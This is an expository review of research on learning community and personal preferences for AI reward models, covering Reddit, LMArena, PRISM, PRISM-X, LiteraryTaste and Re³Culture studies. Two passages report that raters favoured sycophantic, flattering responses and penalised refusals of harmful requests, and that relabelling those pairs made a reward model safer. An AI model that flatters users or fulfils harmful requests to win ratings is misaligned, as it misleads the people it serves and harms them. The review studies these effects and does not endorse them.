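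Each autoencoder learns its own features, so Movva and colleagues used a shared list of attributes to compare datasets. For 10,000 pairs of responses from each dataset, GPT-5-mini judged which response showed each attribute more. Reddit and LMArena voters favoured informality and jokes, while annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavoured them. Reddit voters also favoured responses that stressed harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured them.

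The effects were modest in the separate Reddit analysis. Informal language or slang raised a reply's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and a joke in place of detailed advice raised it by 3. These figures pool many subreddits, with at most 1,000 pairs from each, so they could hide opposite preferences in different subreddits. People wrote the Reddit replies, while language models wrote most of the other responses. Readers may enjoy a joke from a stranger but not from a chatbot, so the contrast with paid annotators does not prove that Reddit users have a different sense of humour.

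*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) found a similar result for PRISM with hand-picked traits. A language model judges which response in each pair shows a trait more. The trait's score, from −1 to 1, is the agreement beyond chance between the model's choices and people's, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. PRISM's annotators preferred politer and less casual language, while LMArena's voters most rewarded structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). A fixed list of traits was enough to find these preferences, and it made the datasets easier to compare.

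Extraction is more useful for finding preferences that nobody thought to look for. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One person had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to reduce waste. A reward model trained on such pairs could wrongly penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

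### Choosing which preferences to adapt to

An accurate model of a group's taste will also reproduce its harmful preferences. On LMArena, the largest effect was that raters disliked refusals, which won 31 percentage points less often than other responses. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response had usually declined a harmful or sexual request that the other had fulfilled.

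Movva and colleagues tested whether correcting these cases would make a reward model safer. They swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly. Changing this small, identifiable part of the data removed the model's tendency to prefer unsafe answers, although it still failed more than half of the safety questions.

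The relabelled data no longer match how LMArena's users voted, so someone who wants to predict a community's votes should keep the original labels. Developers training a chatbot may have good reason to overrule some votes, and the named feature lets them see which ones they are overruling.

A related worry is that a model adapted to a person or group will create an echo chamber by continually confirming what they already believe. Movva and colleagues, who cite a 2023 paper by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues on this risk, suggest adapting only to attributes that seem harmless, such as formatting, and using the same weights for everyone on the rest.

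They tested this on Community Alignment, which records who made each judgment. They first estimated how much each feature's effect varies between annotators:

β_ja ~ Normal(β_j, τ_j²),

where β_ja is the effect of feature j on annotator a, β_j is the average effect and τ_j is the spread. The spread was largest for prose instead of bulleted lists, at 0.42, with the next feature at 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose.

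Movva and colleagues then fitted a general model to annotators who had made few judgments. For each of the other annotators, they started from this model and adjusted only its weight on prose, using up to 16 of the annotator's conversations. This raised the AUC on the annotator's remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, the gains were larger if they chose ones whose responses differed strongly in format. They acknowledge that adapting an uninterpretable model might improve predictions more.

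The gain is small but reliable, and formatting seems a sensible choice. The preference for prose varied significantly with age, gender and education but not with political views, while the effect of mentioning sustainability varied with political views. The experiment did not measure whether selective adaptation prevents echo chambers, which would require following what users read over time.

The safeguard also depends on the model's design. In Movva and colleagues' regression, fixing the weight on a political feature fixes that feature's influence, although politics could still affect predictions through a badly named feature. An attribute-assisted model like PrefPalette also takes the text itself as input, so further training could still teach it a community's preference for traditional views even if the weight on tradition were frozen.

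## Surveys comparing what people say they value with what they reward

Surveying a community's members about how much they value humour or tradition would be simpler than inferring it from votes, and would work even for a new forum that has no votes yet. But the answers are useful to a preference model only if they match how people judge actual texts.

### Whether people know their own weights

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments. When people are asked for a reason, they tend to offer a plausible theory of what should have mattered, so their answer is right only if that theory is correct. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

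Other psychologists compared the weights people state with the weights that policy capturing recovers from their judgments. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this research in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971) and found only partial agreement. People tended to overstate their use of minor cues and understate their reliance on a few major ones.

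In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) asked people to pick out the policy fitted to their own judgments from among other people's. Many succeeded, which suggests that they knew more about their weights than they could state in numbers. The results were less encouraging in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones researchers had derived from their decisions.

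Low agreement between stated and recovered weights can also come from poor measurement. Random error in either set lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of recovered weights).

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. Even if people know their weights perfectly, the observed correlation is only 0.4 when the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

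The fitted equation may also have the wrong form. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* compares equations built from people's stated weights with equations fitted to their judgments. The two equations made very similar predictions for people who described their policy as essentially a weighted sum, but much less similar predictions for people who said their cues interact. Similar predictions are only weak evidence of similar weights, because different weights can produce nearly the same totals.

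### What 1,396 people said and what they rewarded

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues tested people's stated priorities using the PRISM data from late 2023. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,396 participants rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues analyzed seven of these: reflecting the participant's values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity of viewpoints, safety and helpfulness. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 rated responses.

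Nearly everyone says that facts and helpfulness matter, with average importance ratings of 89 and 90. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each attribute's importance relative to the participant's own average. They then let its weight in the ratings depend on that relative importance:

rating = baseline for the conversation + Σ (β_k + γ_k S_ik) x_k + other terms.

x_k is the amount of attribute k in the response, S_ik is the attribute's relative importance to participant i, and β_k is the attribute's average weight. γ_k is positive if people who call an attribute important also reward it more. For example, if β_k = 2 and γ_k = 1, a participant who rates the importance of attribute k one standard deviation above their own average gives 3 extra points for one more unit of it. A participant who rates it one standard deviation below their average gives 1 extra point.

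This method looks for a trend across all participants, so it does not need an accurate estimate of each person's weights. The method still requires a good measure of the attribute, because if x_k mostly measures something else, γ_k can be close to zero even when participants know exactly what they want.

Chen and colleagues compared three measures. The table illustrates them with factuality, and its last two columns give the average γ over all seven attributes.

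| Measure | What it means for factuality | Average γ, measured alone | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Weighted combination of cues | Twelve text features, weighted by how they predict participants' ratings of factuality | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | Average factuality that other participants perceived in responses from the same language model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

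Stated priorities clearly matched only the measure based on other people's perceptions. The result for the combination of cues was intermediate, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.56 once Chen and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in building the measure.

The text proxies failed largely because they did not track what readers perceived. The density of numbers and names had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01 on a standardised scale), whereas longer responses seemed more factual (0.09). Someone who wants facts and rewards responses that seem factual will therefore appear inconsistent if a researcher measures factuality by counting numbers and names.

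Two checks count against the possibility that participants were only rewarding generally good language models. This was a concern because models that people perceived as strong on one attribute tended to seem strong on all of them. The average γ was 0.29 after removing general quality, still clearly above zero, and −0.06 when each priority was paired with perceptions of a different attribute.

Averaging may still explain part of the advantage. The perception measure combines many people's ratings and is fairly reliable, while the combination of cues predicted new participants' perceptions poorly. The effect is also small, since a γ of 0.93 is less than one rating point and a participant's ratings of responses to the same prompt typically spanned 52 points.

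### Requests about length

Length had the strongest influence on ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length added 5.6 points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and almost nothing for cautionary language. The median response was only 57 words, so this doesn't show that people would still prefer longer responses once they reached a page.

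Participants could also write comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these for requests for shorter or longer answers, then checked how the same person rated length in other conversations. People who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in the balance of their requests. The pattern held when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. The seven relative priorities added no detectable information about that weight.

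The search rules missed roughly four fifths of the requests, and about a quarter of their matches were wrong. The pattern is more notable because it appeared despite these errors. However, participants made these requests after reading real responses, and only some participants made any. The result supports asking about concrete features, but it doesn't establish that asking about length in an advance survey would work as well.

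Participants also rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite response. These ratings were closely related to how well they thought the response did on that attribute, but only weakly to its measured features. Participants gave both sets of ratings together, on similarly worded questions, which probably increased the agreement between them.

### How much personal information improves predictions

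Participants differed consistently in what they rewarded. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal.

Identifying those people was much harder. Participants had a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with weights from the other half. Correlations were similarly low in simulations where people had real, stable differences of the estimated size, so six conversations are too few to measure one person's weights.

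Chen and colleagues then predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a new conversation. A linear model trained on other people's ratings was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how various changes affected its accuracy.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Add stated priorities, applied to other people's perceptions | +0.02 |
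| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add the person's written requests | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular language models | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

The best personal information added about one correct answer per 1,000 pairs, while the better pooled model added 11. An apparent benefit from personalisation can therefore be smaller than the benefit from improving the shared model.

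### Personal models in PRISM-X and LiteraryTaste

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM participants back after two years to try language models trained on their earlier ratings. The 530 people who returned came from 52 countries. Each held four conversations, talking to four models at once without knowing which was which.

All four models were based on Llama 3, and the first three started from its version with 8 billion parameters. The first had no extra training. The second learned from all PRISM participants' pooled ratings. The third learned from the same ratings but also had a short learned code for each participant, built from components that all participants shared. The fourth, whose size varied, received a written description of the participant in its prompt. For some participants this description contained only demographics, and for others it also summarised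 their stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

| Model | Chosen as best opening response | Average rating compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No extra training | 22.0% | – |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on other people's ratings. Personal codes added 1.46 rating points on a 100-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. This fits Chen and colleagues' result, but the two findings are not independent because both rely on the short PRISM histories from 2023.

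Changing tastes probably do not explain the small gain. When participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may agree too readily with their own words, but fewer than half chose to edit the text, and most edits were small.

The models given written descriptions may have done poorly partly because their responses were short, rather than because the descriptions were wrong. Their opening responses were the shortest, averaging 262 characters against 355 for the two trained models, and every extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the penalty for written descriptions was no longer significant in people's choices and rankings, while the model with personal codes kept an advantage over the untrained one.

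Participants also gave higher ratings to responses that were more sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering, even after adjusting for length. A survey might not reveal this preference, since few people would list flattery among their priorities. Developers might not want to reproduce it, or the dislike of refusals on LMArena.

Kirk and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each person's demographics and self-descriptions, and had it rank the four conversations the person had held. It identified the favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Much of GPT-4o's success may come from recognising generally better conversations, which doesn't require knowing anything about the person.

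Taste in fiction might suit personal models better. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their habits and the qualities they look for, then had each choose between the texts in 100 pairs. The texts were extracts of about 150 words from novels, poems, amateur stories and AI-written fiction. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement was low (average Fleiss's κ of 0.14).

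A version of ModernBERT trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. A version trained on majority choices predicted other majority choices with 67.7% accuracy. The difference does not measure the benefit of personalisation, because the two models were predicting different things. A fair comparison would have both predict the same individual's choices.

The higher figure is probably also inflated. Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best test result. If they did this separately for every set of ten pairs, a program that guessed at random in each round would average about 74%. On the 200-pair sets used for majority taste, the same program would average only about 55%. A real model gives similar answers from one round to the next, so the true inflation is smaller, but it still raises the scores of the personal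 models more.

Survey answers contained some relevant information, but a model that combined them with many readers' choices did not necessarily do better than one trained on a single reader's choices. Measurement could again be part of the reason, because the survey covered qualities such as a gripping plot and rich characters, which a random 150-word extract can hardly show.

### Whose values a community survey measures

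The results of a community survey also depend on whether it asks members what they value themselves or what they think their community values. Suppose every member of a forum rates tradition 2 out of 5 but believes that most others would rate it 4. The first question would give an average of 2 and the second an average of 4, and surveying more members wouldn't close the gap.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re³Culture, a dataset of 924 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed a questionnaire on the Schwartz values, both for themselves and for most people in their culture. They also ranked the values relevant to realistic dilemmas from each point of view. The value profiles from the questionnaire and the rankings were similar but not the same. The same people completed both tasks, so differences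 in who took part cannot explain the gap.

Yao and colleagues suggest that beliefs about a community may exaggerate its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes or lag behind changes in members' values. Members' answers about their own values avoid these problems but may include tastes that nobody regards as a shared standard. It isn't clear which a model of Reddit votes should use, since a member might upvote a joke for being funny or downvote it for not belonging in the forum.

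Either question also needs a broad sample. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.31, nearly as large as the 0.35 between cultures. A survey answered mainly by a forum's youngest or most active members could therefore misrepresent the rest.

Asking a language model to answer for a community does not avoid the problem. Yao and colleagues told models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro to answer a questionnaire from the perspective of each culture. The models' answers were usually closer to people's answers than when the prompt named no culture, but answers from random samples of real members were closer still. The simulated answers tended to match adults aged 18 to 44 better than older adults. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture,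 they were closer to what members thought their community valued than to what members valued themselves.

The favoured groups varied somewhat between cultures and models, and a closer match doesn't mean that a model represents any group well. But naming a culture in a prompt still implicitly gives some of its members more influence than others. ComPO uses a subreddit's name differently, because it trains the model on the forum's votes. The model learns what the name means from those votes, so it will favour the people who vote most.

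### From general values to particular judgments

PrefPalette assumes that the weight on a value can change with the post, and Re³Culture supports this. Participants emphasized conformity more than self-direction in dilemmas about law and social justice (0.20 versus 0.15), but self-direction more than conformity in dilemmas about personal life choices (0.36 versus 0.12). A single set of priorities from a questionnaire therefore cannot fit both topics.

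Yao and colleagues also tested whether people's questionnaire answers predicted how they would rank values in a particular dilemma. The answers predicted the order of two values correctly only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was demanding because it compared a participant's top value only with other values the participant had selected as relevant. A questionnaire might be better at predicting which values a person would select. GPT-5.4 also matched each participant's wording to one of the ten Schwartz values, which could have added errors.

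Choices are an imperfect guide to values too. Yao and colleagues examined written feedback from 775 PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. People cited agreement with their values as a reason for preferring a response in only 11.4% of the feedback, while they mentioned helpfulness in 55.7%. They also did not mention values steadily more often as the two responses differed more in their values. If Reddit users vote in a similar way, a model could predict their votes well while learning little about their values.

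A survey can also distinguish people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Two Re³Culture participants, one from Singapore and one from China, wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation. The Singaporean prioritized accurate information, while the Chinese participant prioritized public safety and social order. Their votes alone would not show this difference, which could matter when accuracy conflicts with safety or order.

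### What a survey can supply to a community model

Surveys are most promising where votes contain little information. For example, if a forum's moderators delete most jokes, members can still say whether they would enjoy more of them. Their answers could also suggest attributes missing from a list like PrefPalette's, such as whether a reply repeats an earlier one.

Answers to abstract questions are a poor source for the weights. A member asked "How important is humour here?" has to imagine the kind of humour, the type of thread and the competing reply. A better survey would show members two versions of a reply to a real post, differing mainly in humour, and ask which one they would upvote. This would supply the human judgments that ValueScope's rewrites lack and test whether members respond to humour as the model predicts. Asking separately which version suits the forum would distinguish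 personal taste from perceived norms.

The survey's results would still need checking against votes, because the members who answer may not be the ones who vote, and people may judge differently when scrolling through a thread. PRISM and LiteraryTaste used paid participants who judged texts in private, and Re³Culture studied national cultures. None compared what a forum's members say they value with how that forum votes.
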